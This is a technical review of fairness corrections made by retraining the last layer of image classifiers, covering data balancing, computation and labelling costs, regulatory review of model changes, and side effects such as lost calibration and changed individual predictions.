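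Automatic feature reweighting, a 2023 method by Qiu and co-authors, goes further by giving more weight to examples on which the original network does badly. The weight of example i is proportional to

β × exp(−γ × pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the network assigned to the correct label, β is one divided by the size of the example's class, and γ sets the strength. With γ = 4, a blond man whom the network considers 20% likely to be blond counts about 20 times as much as a blond woman at 95%. Standard networks miss a much larger share of blond men than of blond women, so the weights shift attention towards the men without using gender labels. With γ = 0, the method reduces to class-balanced retraining.

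None of these experiments included a fairness penalty. They support the view that balanced data explains much of the gain from last-layer retraining, but they don't rule out a further gain from a penalty.

### Weighting rare examples instead of discarding common ones

FDR balances its data by discarding photographs, keeping only 6,276, or about 3% of CelebA's training and validation images. The alternative is to keep every photograph and count errors on the rare group more heavily.

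Stromberg and colleagues compared the two approaches in theory, for classes rather than demographic groups. When the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per feature, their formula, described earlier, gives 7 as the weight that equalises the two classes' errors. The usual weight, the ratio of the class sizes, would be 4. The table shows the error rates their equations give for this case when the class averages are four standard deviations apart.

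| Method | Rare class, error | Common class, error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Usual weight, 4 | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Equalising weight, 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Discarding surplus examples | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Discarding examples leaves only two per feature instead of five. This equalises the errors almost entirely by making the common class much worse, and the rare class barely improves. Choosing between weights of 4 and 7 matters far less here than choosing between weighting and discarding.

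Applying the formula to real images requires choosing how many features to count. Stromberg and colleagues count only the independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the features. For hair texture in CelebA, there are three. With 20 retraining images, 21% of them from the rare class, the equalising weight is 5.3 rather than the usual 3.8. With 1,000 images, the two weights are nearly equal. By this count, several thousand balanced photographs are more than enough to retrain a last layer, so discarding the rest should do FDR little harm.

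The method can fail even with few effective features. In the task of telling deer from horses with 20 images and nine effective features, the formula has no solution, and no weight up to 60 made the two error rates equal in the experiment. When the classes are very far apart, weighting can overcorrect and do worse than no correction, although all the errors are tiny in that case.

By contrast, Hill and colleagues found that on CelebA, discarding examples to balance the groups consistently gave better worst-group accuracy than weighting examples or drawing some of them more often. They set weights by the usual ratio and balanced four groups instead of two classes, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. A developer should probably try both.

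### Comparison with well-tuned standard training

The apparent gain from any fairness method also depends on how good the baseline is. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, published in February 2026, compared standard training with 13 other methods on seven image datasets, trying 100 to 200 settings for each method on each dataset. Well-tuned standard training often matched or beat the specialised methods, and no method was best everywhere.

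The benchmark includes deep feature reweighting and a fairness penalty on the whole network, but not the two together. In the next table, the gap is the difference in percentage points between demographic groups' rates of correct predictions, averaged over the two true labels. The CelebA task is to recognise wavy hair.

| Method | CelebA, gap | CelebA, accuracy | Waterbirds, gap | Waterbirds, accuracy |
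|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 18.1 | 86.6% | 33.5 | 85.6% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 18.2 | 86.6% | 2.2 | 89.8% |
| Penalty on the whole network | 6.1 | 85.6% | 12.5 | 86.5% |

Retraining the last layer on balanced data nearly removed the gap on Waterbirds but did not reduce the gap for wavy hair. The penalty removed two thirds of the wavy hair gap. According to the paper, fairness problems may be harder to fix than artificial correlations like the backgrounds in Waterbirds, so findings that rest heavily on that dataset call for caution.

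The way the benchmark selects models may explain part of the CelebA result. Its rule gives priority to models that are more accurate than the standard model for both demographic groups, then picks the one with the smallest difference in accuracy between the groups. This rule can exclude a last layer that evens out error rates but is somewhat less accurate. The whole-network penalty may have avoided the overfitting described earlier because training stopped once validation results no longer improved.

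The penalty's gains often came from levelling down, as it lowered performance for both demographic groups on five of the seven test sets. Deep feature reweighting improved performance for both groups on all seven datasets when measured on validation data, but on only two when measured on test data. This is probably because the method fits its last layer to validation data, which makes its results there too optimistic. The same concern applies to FDR's settings.

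Random image changes during training, such as rotations, improved performance for both groups on all seven test sets. They don't target fairness, and the equalized odds gap on wavy hair was still 18.3 points.

### An experiment that would isolate the penalty

A cleaner test would use the same photographs for all four versions of the last layer. Researchers would set aside an equal number from each CelebA group before training the feature extractor. They would then weight the groups by their natural shares (44.0%, 41.1%, 14.1% and 0.9%) for the unbalanced versions and equally for the balanced ones. This would change only the balance while keeping the number of blond men and their role in earlier training the same. The equalized odds penalty should divide by the number of people with the same true label, so that its target is the same with or without balancing.

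The unpenalised method should also be tuned as thoroughly as the penalised one. Instead of training a single balanced layer, researchers should vary the four group weights freely, testing as many combinations as the penalised method has settings. They would choose the settings for both methods on a third set of images, then compare the methods' fairness gaps at the same accuracy.

The loss of a last layer is convex, meaning that every local minimum is also a global one, so the layer that minimises the largest group loss on the fitted data also minimises a weighted sum of the four group losses for some choice of weights. The max-min objective is therefore only a way of finding good weights. The accuracy equality penalty is also a reweighting when α is below ½ on balanced data, but FDR used α = 5, and at that value making predictions worse for the better-off sex lowers the penalised loss.

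The equalized odds penalty has no such equivalence because it acts on average probabilities instead of losses, so the experiment matters most for this penalty. CelebA has 1,749 blond men in total. Rotating the split so that each of them is in the test set once, with a new feature extractor each time, would give nearly ten times as many test cases as the usual 180. If the penalised layers still had smaller gaps than the best weighted layers at equal accuracy, the penalty itself would account for the difference.

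## What retraining the last layer costs in computation, data and access

Refitting a last layer takes almost no computation for a developer who already has a trained network and its stored features. Most of the work is in labelling people from rare groups, getting access to the features and testing the changed model. Output post-processing requires most of the same work, so computation gives little reason to prefer one method to the other.

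### Counting the operations

FDR trains 1,026 numbers in a ResNet-18 and leaves the other eleven million unchanged. That ratio is a poor measure of the computation saved, because every photograph must still pass through the whole network to produce its features. For a photograph of the usual 224 by 224 pixels, one pass takes about 1.8 billion multiplications, each followed by an addition.

A developer can calculate the frozen features once and store them. For the 6,276 photographs in the balanced CelebA set, this takes

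6,276 × 1.8 billion ≈ 11.3 trillion multiply-additions

Each training step then multiplies a photograph's 512 features by the weights for two classes, which is 1,024 multiply-additions. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about as many again. Mao and colleagues used 1,000 steps for the equalized odds objective on CelebA, so the whole fit takes

2 × 1,024 × 6,276 × 1,000 ≈ 12.9 billion multiply-additions

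This is about a thousandth of the computation needed to extract the features, or as much as the network uses to process seven photographs. The stored features take up about 13 megabytes.

Most of the saving comes from storing the features, not from freezing the weights. A developer who froze the network but ran it again at every step would put 6.3 million photographs through it, which takes as much computation as 13 rounds of full training on CelebA. However, storing the features prevents random crops and flips from varying between steps, unless the developer stores features for several versions of each photograph.

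Output post-processing needs scores instead of features, but computing them takes almost the same amount of computation, because the last layer adds only 1,024 multiply-additions to the 1.8 billion needed for the features. Choosing the thresholds afterwards takes little more than sorting the scores.

| Task on CelebA with a ResNet-18 | Multiply-additions |
|---|---|
| Features for the balanced set | 11 trillion |
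| Fitting the last layer once | 0.013 trillion |
| Scores or features for the validation set | 36 trillion |
| Training the whole network, one round | 880 trillion |
| Training the whole network, 50 rounds | 44,000 trillion |

The last two rows assume that a training step takes three times as much computation as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb. The fifty rounds match what Kirichenko and colleagues used for their CelebA network, a larger ResNet-50.

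FDR also needs features for the validation set to choose α, which brings its total computation to about 5% of one round of full training. Fitting thresholds to the validation set takes 4%. Both are negligible compared with training the original network.

### Repeating the fit

A developer needs a separate fit for each value of α and each definition of fairness, and usually tries several learning rates and training lengths too. Mao and colleagues' search across the three fairness measures comes to 132 fits, averaging 1,250 steps each. Together, these fits take about a fifth of the computation needed to extract the balanced set's features. Repeating every fit twenty times would still take only about 5% of the computation for one round of full training, provided all the fits share one feature extractor.

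The same search over the whole network would require 132 complete training runs. Because the right α is seldom known beforehand, last-layer retraining has a practical advantage that a comparison of single runs does not show.

Refitting the last layer takes little computation, and averaging the weights from several refits can improve worst-group accuracy. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the last layer to one random balanced sample of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 85%. Averaging the weights from fits to three such samples raised it to 88.6%, and further fits added little.

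Retraining more of the network took more computation and did not help in their experiments. When they retrained parts of the network from scratch on balanced validation data, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 88.3% for the last layer, 83.0% for the last block and 77.8% for all layers. The validation data has far too few blond men to train a whole network from scratch. Mao and colleagues, who had more than eight times as many blond men in their data, got better results from an early block than from the last layer.

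### Measured running times

Published timings agree with this arithmetic. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a last layer to 1.2 million images in minutes on one graphics processor, after extracting the features once. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) reports that deep feature reweighting on a newer processor, an H100, took 148 minutes in total for CelebA and 20 minutes for Waterbirds. Standard training took nearly all of that time, and the paper describes the last-layer step as "effectively free".

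Last-layer retraining takes little computation for a developer who already has a suitable network, but one starting from nothing must run standard training first. In that case, another method can be faster. The same comparison includes a method that trains a branching set of classifiers, needs no group labels and took 42 minutes on CelebA. It finished sooner because it trains on a much smaller, rebalanced sample for most of the time.

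Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, measured how long it takes to change the balance between fairness and accuracy. They trained a ResNet-18 with a small two-layer classifier on CelebA for 100 rounds, using one A100 processor and demographic parity as the fairness measure. The last column shows their figures multiplied out for ten different balances.

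| Method | First training | Each change of balance | Ten balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO (whole network, one balance per run) | 4,580 s | 4,580 s | 12.7 hours |
| FairBiNN (whole network, one balance per run) | 2,240 s | 2,240 s | 6.2 hours |
| YOTO (one network that takes the balance as an input) | 1,770 s | 0 s | 0.5 hours |
| FairBayes (standard training, then group thresholds) | 1,780 s | 0.05 s | 0.5 hours |
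| GFB (training designed for later thresholds) | 2,980 s | 0.05 s | 0.8 hours |

Sakata and Fukuchi did not time last-layer retraining, but its total running time should be close to that of FairBayes. Both start from standard training, and retraining the last layer would add seconds at most. FairBayes adds 0.05 seconds, but the difference would hardly matter.

FairBayes can be adjusted quickly, but its range of trade-offs on CelebA was worse than EPO's and better than FairBiNN's. GFB, Sakata and Fukuchi's method, did better than all four. It trains the network to place examples near the decision boundary of the fairest classifier, where a small change in the threshold has more effect. A developer who expects fairness requirements to change might therefore accept 20 extra minutes of training for better adjustments later. Both FairBayes and GFB need each person's sensitive attribute when the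 model is used.

Cruz and Hardt measured running times on tabular data, in the experiments where thresholds matched or beat the other methods. Post-processing added little to the time needed to fit the base model. Calculating scores took most of the extra time, while the linear program that sets the thresholds usually took a few seconds.

Two methods that enforce fairness during training, exponentiated gradient and grid search, took 10 to 100 times as long as the base model. They combine many models, and Cruz and Hardt reserved 64 gigabytes of memory for each job instead of the usual minimum of 16. FairGBM, which builds the fairness constraint into gradient boosting, added relatively little time. Enforcing fairness during training is therefore slow when the method has to fit the model repeatedly, but even that is practical for a last layer on stored features.

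The whole study used 20,526 processor hours, or about two weeks on a 64-core machine. The median job took 10 minutes, but the average was 112 minutes because a few slow methods dominated the total.

### Replacing the last layer with boosted trees

Hospitals often lack the data and computing resources to retrain an entire diagnostic model. In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) therefore tested a low-computation replacement for the last layer of a chest X-ray network. They froze a DenseNet-121, compressed its 1,024 features and trained a new classifier on them to detect four conditions: an enlarged heart, lung opacity, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs. They used 112,105 images from CheXpert and 139,508 from MIMIC, a collection from another hospital.

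The new classifier is XGBoost, which uses gradient boosting with decision trees. Unlike an ordinary last layer, it is not linear, so it can treat a feature as evidence for a disease in one kind of patient and against it in another. This solves the earlier problem of light hair having opposite meanings for men and women. The results therefore support retraining on frozen features, which takes little computation, but not the narrower claim that a new weighted sum is enough.

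Nor did the training objective include a fairness penalty. Fairness came in only when Mottez and colleagues chose the settings, by maximising

overall performance − (gap by sex + gap by age + gap by race)

They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a model finds patients with a condition while limiting false alarms. Before the change, the average gap on CheXpert was 1.6 points by sex, 4.1 by age and 8.7 by race.

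The new classifier has about 20,000 trained parameters, compared with about 8 million in the full DenseNet-121. A linear last layer for the same four conditions would have 4,100. Mottez and colleagues compared their classifier with four ways of retraining the whole network: weighted sampling, adversarial training, adding altered images for groups with poor results, and active learning, which adds the images the model is least certain about. They found that replacing the last layer reduced bias about as well as these methods or better, "at a fraction of the computational cost". The parameter counts are only indirect evidence of the saving in computation, because a tree's parameters and a network's weights take different amounts of work to fit.

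Adding active learning to the new classifier gave the largest reduction in bias on both CheXpert and MIMIC. This version started with 15,000 labelled images and added 2,000 in each of ten rounds, so it needed 35,000 in total.

They also tried a linear classifier (logistic regression) on the same frozen features. It performed well overall and reduced the gaps by sex and age, but was less effective at reducing those by race. They attribute this to imbalance in the data, where 78% of the patients are White, 15% Asian and 7% Black. Balanced data or a fairness penalty might have helped the linear classifier, so the comparison doesn't show that trees are necessary.

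Their clearest before-and-after figures are for women with fluid around the lungs. The table shows the share of cases the model missed.

| | White women | Asian women | Black women | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 15.9% | 13.6% | 15.4% | 2.3 points |
| After | 14.9% | 13.9% | 14.3% | 1.0 point |

The largest difference in false alarms also fell from 1.5 to 0.7 percentage points. The model missed fewer cases among White and Black women but slightly more among Asian women. These changes are small, and some of the narrowing may be due to chance. Images of Black patients with this condition make up 2.4% of the CheXpert data, or at most about 2,700 images of men and women together. Even with all of them in the test set, the rate of missed cases among Black women would have a standard error of about one percentage point.

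Mottez and colleagues chose thresholds so that the model would find more than 95% of cases, but it missed about 14% to 16%. The thresholds probably came from different data and did not transfer well. Thresholds still need checking on new patients after the last layer is replaced.

### Finding and labelling the rare group

Group labels are likely to cost more than computation. CelebA includes a gender label for every photograph, but most datasets don't. Suppose a developer had only the hair-colour labels and wanted to build FDR's balanced set. The training and validation images include 27,323 blond people, of whom 1,569 are men. To find all of these men, the developer would have to check the gender of every blond person, or about 17 people for each man found. About 3,250 more checks would supply the non-blond men and women. In total, the developer would need more than 30,000 gender labels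 to obtain 6,276 usable photographs.

Choosing thresholds can require fewer labels than retraining the last layer, because there are only two numbers to set. The validation set's 3,056 blond people include 182 men, and a few hundred non-blond people would complete a balanced sample. This advantage isn't decisive, since Kirichenko and colleagues also fitted a last layer to a sample of this size.

Testing also requires labels, though the methods differ less in how many they need. The test set contains few blond men, so the margin of error for that group is wide. Halving it would take four times as many blond men, which means collecting a test set of about 80,000 photographs. The final test also needs fresh data, because when a developer compares dozens of settings on the same validation images, the best result is partly luck.

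Changing the decision threshold requires less testing than retraining the last layer, because it does not change how people are ranked within a demographic group. A developer can evaluate a new threshold from stored test-set scores, or a new last layer from stored test-set features, without running the whole network again.

### Access to the model

Post-processing requires only the scores, whereas last-layer retraining requires the features for every photograph, both to fit the new layer and to use it. Because FDR discards the old last layer, a customer could apply FDR without seeing any of the vendor's weights, as long as the vendor's service returned the features. The customer could then run the new layer as a separate program.

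The table compares the main costs with those of retraining the whole network under a fairness penalty.

| Cost | New last layer with a penalty | Output post-processing | Whole network with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | One pass over the data, then a tiny fit | One pass over the data, then a search for thresholds | Many rounds of training |
| New balance between fairness and accuracy | New fit on stored features | New thresholds on stored scores | New training run |
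| New fairness measure | New penalty and new fit | New search, if the method supports the measure | New penalty and new training run |
| Repeated runs | Cheap; averaging several fits can help | Usually unnecessary, unless the method makes random choices | Expensive |
| Group labels | For the retraining set and the tests | For the threshold set and the tests | For the training set and the tests |
| Access | Features | Scores | All weights, and control of training |
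| Sensitive attribute at the time of use | Not needed | Usually needed, unless the method predicts it | Not needed |
| Testing after a change | All error rates and rankings | Error rates; rankings within groups stay the same | All error rates and rankings |

The sensitive attribute can be the hardest item in the table to obtain. A hospital that already records each patient's sex can apply separate thresholds without collecting more data. An online service that has only a photograph would have to ask its users their gender or infer it, and a lender may not be allowed to ask. The retrained layer doesn't need the attribute for each new person, but it requires more labels and wider access at the start.

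### When a changed model needs a new review

Some models need a regulator's approval, and the paperwork for a change can then take far more effort than the computation. In the United States, manufacturers of many medical devices must submit a notification called a 510(k) to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) gives nonbinding recommendations on when a software change may require a new 510(k).

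According to RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, a change would likely need a new submission under the 2016 draft of that guidance if it could create or alter a hazardous situation, call for a new safety measure or affect how the device works clinically. Returning a device to its most recently cleared specification would most likely not need one. A manufacturer could therefore probably restore the old last layer without another review if the new one caused problems.

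The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) says the rule covers changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It adds that substantial changes to an algorithm are likely to need a new submission, and that manufacturers must consider the combined effect of several small changes. Several minor refits could therefore together need review.

Manufacturers can avoid repeated submissions to the FDA by getting future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to FDA slides, a plan should describe the intended changes, how they will be made and checked, and their likely impact. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains the guidance as of December 2024, and the current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

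Last-layer retraining seems well suited to such a plan. A manufacturer could state that only the last layer will change, specify the range of α and the make-up of the retraining data, and set a minimum accuracy for each group of patients. Regulators would find it harder to assess a plan to retrain the entire network, because the features could also change.

A changed threshold does not appear to get special treatment under these tests, which depend on what a change does to the device. A lower threshold that makes a device flag more patients affects its clinical functioning just as new weights would. Thresholds that differ by sex could even look like the larger change, because the device would need each patient's sex as a new input. However, a manufacturer can describe a range of thresholds precisely in an advance plan and calculate the error rates for each one.

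The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The definition mentions neither weights nor thresholds, so a provider who expects to adjust either one has good reason to include the adjustment in the original assessment.

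## What the edit changes in the model and what it leaves in place

Retraining the last layer changes the model's decisions about some individuals, but the features still contain whatever the network has learned about gender or race.

### Why most of the new weights were zero

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert compared the last layer before and after deep feature reweighting, which uses balanced data but no fairness penalty. They used a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, on Waterbirds and on photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. A coloured patch appears on the patient's skin in 8,349 of the 17,881 benign images but in none of the malignant ones, so a network can treat the patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. The researchers created the missing group, malignant lesions with patches, by pasting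 patches into 60 validation images and 479 test images of malignant lesions.

After retraining, an average of 96% of the last-layer weights were zero for the skin lesions and 65% for Waterbirds over five runs. Le and colleagues had not expected such high percentages and took them to mean that retraining finds many irrelevant features and removes their influence.

Much of this follows from how the method fits the layer. It minimises

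prediction loss + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

where λ sets the strength of what statisticians call an ℓ1 penalty. A weight leaves zero only if this lowers the prediction loss by more than λ per unit of weight. When two features carry the same information, the fit can keep one and drop the other, so a zero weight doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant or misleading.

The size of the retraining set matters too. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, shows that when the features vary continuously, such a fit has at most as many non-zero weights as there are examples. The balanced skin-lesion set has at most 240 images, so at least 1,808 of the 2,048 weights, or 88%, had to be zero whatever the images showed. For Waterbirds, the validation set allows up to 744 balanced images, which forces at least 64% of the weights to zero in a single fit. (Averaging several fits,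 as the original method does, loosens this limit, because a weight then stays at zero only if every fit drops the feature.)

The finding may not apply to FDR, because Mao and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks weights but does not normally make them exactly zero.

### Where the retrained model looks

Le and colleagues also drew heat maps of the evidence behind each prediction. In a ResNet, every feature is the average of a grid of activations A that covers the image. The heat at position u is the sum of those activations, weighted by the last layer:

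heat(u) = w₁A₁(u) + w₂A₂(u) + … + w_dA_d(u)

The heat map's average over the whole image equals the model's score without the constant term. New last-layer weights therefore change the map even though the activations stay the same.

The paper shows heat maps for three benign lesions with patches. In one, the heat moved from the patch to the lesion. In the other two, the lesion became hotter but the patch still contributed. Maps for single features show that some responded only to patches or bare skin, and retraining had given these zero weight. Others responded only to the lesion. A third group responded to the lesion when there was no patch but switched to the patch when there was one, which may explain why the patch still contributed. A zero weight for such a feature discards evidence about the lesion, while any other weight lets the patch affect the prediction. Subtracting a patch-only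 feature could cancel the patch's contribution but would not restore the evidence about the lesion.

For this reason, Le and colleagues judged that the model's reasoning may still be flawed, even though its worst-group accuracy improved. The maps are weak evidence on their own because they cover only a handful of selected images. The researchers accept that the maps may be inaccurate, and that focusing on a lesion is not the same as using its border or colour as a doctor would.

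Their accuracy figures make a stronger case that patches still matter.

| Test group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Before retraining, pasting a patch onto images of malignant lesions made almost no difference to the model's accuracy. Afterwards, the model was 13 percentage points more accurate on malignant lesions with a patch than on those without. All the patches on malignant lesions were pasted in, while those on benign lesions were real. The new layer may have learned to tell the two kinds of patch apart, although the paper does not test this.

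### What a replacement layer inherits

The edit leaves gender as easy to read from the features as before, and it does not affect other tasks that share the feature extractor. If a hospital uses one network to detect two diseases, correcting the last layer for one leaves detection of the other unchanged. The developer can undo the edit completely by restoring the old layer, which takes about four kilobytes to store for a two-class ResNet-18.

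The drawback is that the correction exists only in the new layer. Refitting that layer on the original data without a penalty uses the same features and labels as before, so it should produce much the same unfair solution. Refitting on balanced data without the penalty keeps part of the fairness gain, as in Mao and colleagues' CelebA results.

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, observed this return of bias in language models that predict a person's occupation from a biography. They trained whole models on altered data, froze the features and refitted the classification layer on the original data. Their main measure of bias is the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and how much better the model performs for women than for men in that occupation. A correlation of zero is best.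 They also measured how easily a separate classifier could learn gender from the features, where a higher score means it is easier.

| Training data | Ease of reading gender | Bias before refitting | Bias after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by discarding examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Removing gendered words produced a small correction that lasted. Balancing produced a much larger one, but most of it disappeared when the layer was refitted. One measure still stayed low after refitting (1.32, against 9.70 for the model trained on the original data). It compares the true occupations of women and men who receive the same prediction.

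Orgad and colleagues also froze a language model and trained only a classification layer on top of it, using balanced data, which is close to last-layer retraining. The correlation was just 0.15. They call this kind of correction superficial because the features still hold the bias. It is superficial for a developer who plans to reuse the features, but people who receive decisions from the corrected model still benefit. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the classification layer can remove a significant amount of bias.

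### Fairness trained into the features

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, tried to make a correction that still works when the classifier is replaced. They trained a classifier together with a small encoder that transforms the features. The training objective penalizes the distance covariance between the transformed features and the sensitive attribute among people with the same label. Distance covariance measures whether people whose features are far apart also tend to differ in the attribute, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent.

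They then froze the encoder, discarded the classifier and trained a new one with no fairness term. The table shows the average gap in true positive rates over 20 runs, in percentage points.

| Dataset and attribute | No correction | Original classifier | New classifier | Reduction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOJI (sentiment), dialect | 38.95 | 10.47 | 10.93 | 98.4% |
| BIOS (occupation), gender | 15.59 | 9.01 | 9.52 | 92.2% |
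| CelebA (wavy hair), gender | 29.14 | 3.49 | 5.49 | 92.2% |

Replacing the classifier changed accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. The gaps on two tabular datasets were small from the start, so they provide little evidence about whether gaps persist. On one of these datasets, bank marketing, the gap was slightly larger with the new classifier (2.73) than with the uncorrected model (2.42).

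A bound in the paper explains why the correction can persist. For any new classifier, the difference between two demographic groups' average scores is at most

M / (2pq) × √(distance covariance)

where p and q are the groups' shares of the population and M limits how sharply the scores can vary with the features. A version for people with the same label has the same form. Men make up 5.7% of the blond people in CelebA's training set, which makes the limit more than four times looser than it would be for equal numbers of men and women. Last-layer retraining leaves the distance covariance unchanged, so it gains no such protection.

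Shi and colleagues did not compare their method with last-layer retraining. Their encoder also sits on top of a frozen network, so removing both the encoder and the classifier recovers the original features. The two methods differ mainly in how much of the model a later user can replace before losing the correction.

### Different people can pay for the same improvement

A fairness score summarizes rates for whole groups, so it does not show whose outcome changed. Suppose a model accepts too few women. One correction could accept a woman the old model rejected, and another could reject a man it accepted. Both might produce the same accuracy and fairness score.

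Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, measured how often this happens. They trained an ordinary neural network on each of five tabular datasets and corrected it with methods that change the data, the training or the outputs, tuned to similar accuracy and fairness. On every dataset, of the people whose prediction was changed by at least one method, fewer than 9% had it changed by all of them. A single unusual method can lower this figure, but it still shows that the choice of method largely decides who is affected.

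Which predictions change also depends partly on chance. On the Adult income data, group thresholds changed 8.6% of predictions on average, and nearly all of these changed in all ten runs. Exponentiated gradient, which combines many models, changed 18.9% on average, but only 0.06% of predictions changed in all ten runs. More than a third of its changes went in the direction that widens the gap between men and women. One method gave the favourable prediction to about 17% of people and another to about 9%, at similar accuracy and fairness.

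Krco and colleagues recommend output corrections when a developer wants to change few decisions. But in their own results on Dutch census data, an output method that flips uncertain predictions changed 48% of decisions, more than any other method.

None of these experiments includes last-layer retraining, but Mao and colleagues' CelebA results give a minimum for the number of predicted labels it changed there. Their standard network labelled 94.6% of the 19,962 test photographs correctly, compared with 86.3% for FDR with the equalized odds objective. At least 1,650 or so labels must therefore have changed, about nine times the number of blond men in the test set. In the skin-lesion experiment, the retrained model correctly flagged roughly 265 more malignant lesions and wrongly flagged roughly 345 more benign ones. Among patients with a benign lesion and no patch, the share with a false alarm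 rose from 6% to 22%.

A last-layer edit can also change how people rank within a demographic group, such as people of the same sex. *Reranking individuals* (2024) plots each person's score before a correction against their score afterwards, for methods that change the data or the training. The plots separate people whom the correction "upgrades" to a positive prediction from those whom it "downgrades". The same plot would be informative for a last-layer edit.

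### Levelling down depends on how the groups are drawn

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) traces levelling down to the usual goal of maximising accuracy while enforcing equality. If a model already does about as well as it can for each group, equality can only come from doing worse for at least one of them. The paper allows exceptions when model selection has failed or the model is too simple to treat groups differently. A standard CelebA network performs far below its best on blond men, so retraining has room to improve its accuracy on them.

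Whether FDR levels down depends on which groups one compares. On CelebA, the max-min objective helped the rarest group, with worst-group accuracy roughly double that of the fully trained network. The accuracy equality objective closed the gap between men and women by making the model less accurate for both. The reported gaps and overall accuracies, combined with the test set's mix of men and women, imply that accuracy for each sex was at least 91.5% with the fully trained network and below 88.5% with FDR.

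For methods that retrain the whole network, Zietlow and colleagues found that a better equalized odds score did not show whether accuracy had improved for anyone. They recommend judging a model by its accuracy on the worst-off group and collecting more data for that group. To simulate collecting more data, they blended existing faces into new ones and added these for whichever group had the lowest accuracy on held-out images. Across 32 CelebA labels, with four groups per label, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. Adding synthetic faces without targeting the worst group left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged at 61.8%.

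### What happens to the probabilities

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match real frequencies. Retraining on balanced data can make the model less calibrated because the new layer learns from data in which the rare outcome is more common than it is in reality.

The size of the distortion follows from Bayes' rule. If the features reveal a person's sex and the layer can use that information, fitting to FDR's balanced set multiplies the odds of "blond" by

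share of that sex who are not blond / share of that sex who are blond

| | Blond in the training set | Odds multiplied by | A true chance of 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 24.2% | 3.1 | 26% |
| Men | 2.0% | 48 | 84% |

A real last layer will only approximate these numbers, and a fairness penalty will change them again. But the overstatement should still be much larger for men than for women, so no single adjustment can correct the probabilities for both sexes. Correcting each sex separately would require knowing each person's sex, and would largely restore the old decisions if the threshold stayed at 50%.

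Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested balancing on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They trained models on the original data and on versions with equal numbers of people with and without the outcome, which they made by discarding common cases, duplicating rare ones or creating synthetic ones. Balancing lowered the average AUC by 0.002 to 0.01, so the models ranked patients no better than those trained on the original data. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), rose by 0.029 to 0.080. If miscalibration explains the whole increase, even the smaller rise means the probabilities were typically off by about 17 percentage points.

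These experiments balanced outcomes, not demographic groups, and did not use frozen image features. But they included logistic regression, the same kind of model as a two-class last layer, and FDR also builds its balanced set by discarding common cases. Andersen and colleagues also cite simulations in which standard recalibration did not fully repair the damage. In other simulations they cite, moving the threshold of a calibrated model found as many rare cases as retraining on balanced data.

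Mao and colleagues report no measure of calibration for FDR. Miscalibration matters little if a system only outputs labels, but a doctor who reads the model's score as a risk could be badly misled. If the old layer is well calibrated, a developer can avoid this problem by running both layers on the same features, taking the probability from the old layer and the decision from the new one.

### Measurements to take before and after

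Krco and colleagues propose five comparisons between an old model and its replacement: how many predictions change, in which direction, what happens to acceptance or error rates, who is affected, and which subgroups the correction neglects. The table adapts these to a last-layer edit and adds checks for the other side effects.

| Measurement | Side effect it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of predictions that change, by group and direction | A small gain for one group that costs many other people |
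| Accuracy and both error rates for every combination of label and attribute | Levelling down |
| The same rates by age, skin tone or other recorded attributes | Unfairness that has moved elsewhere |
| Each person's old score against the new one | Reordering within a group |
| Predicted against actual frequency, and Brier score, by group | Lost calibration |
| Predictions with a suspect cue added or removed, such as a skin patch | Continued use of a misleading cue |
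| Ease of reading the attribute from the features (one test is enough, as they do not change) | Risk for anyone who reuses the features |
| Fairness gap after refitting the layer without the penalty | How much of the correction a later refit would lose |

All of these tests except the one that adds or removes a cue can run on stored features, using images that were not used to fit either layer. The calibration check also needs images in their natural proportions, since a balanced test set would hide the distortion. Disagreement between layers fitted to different random balanced sets shows how many changes are due to chance, as in the test for hidden group thresholds.
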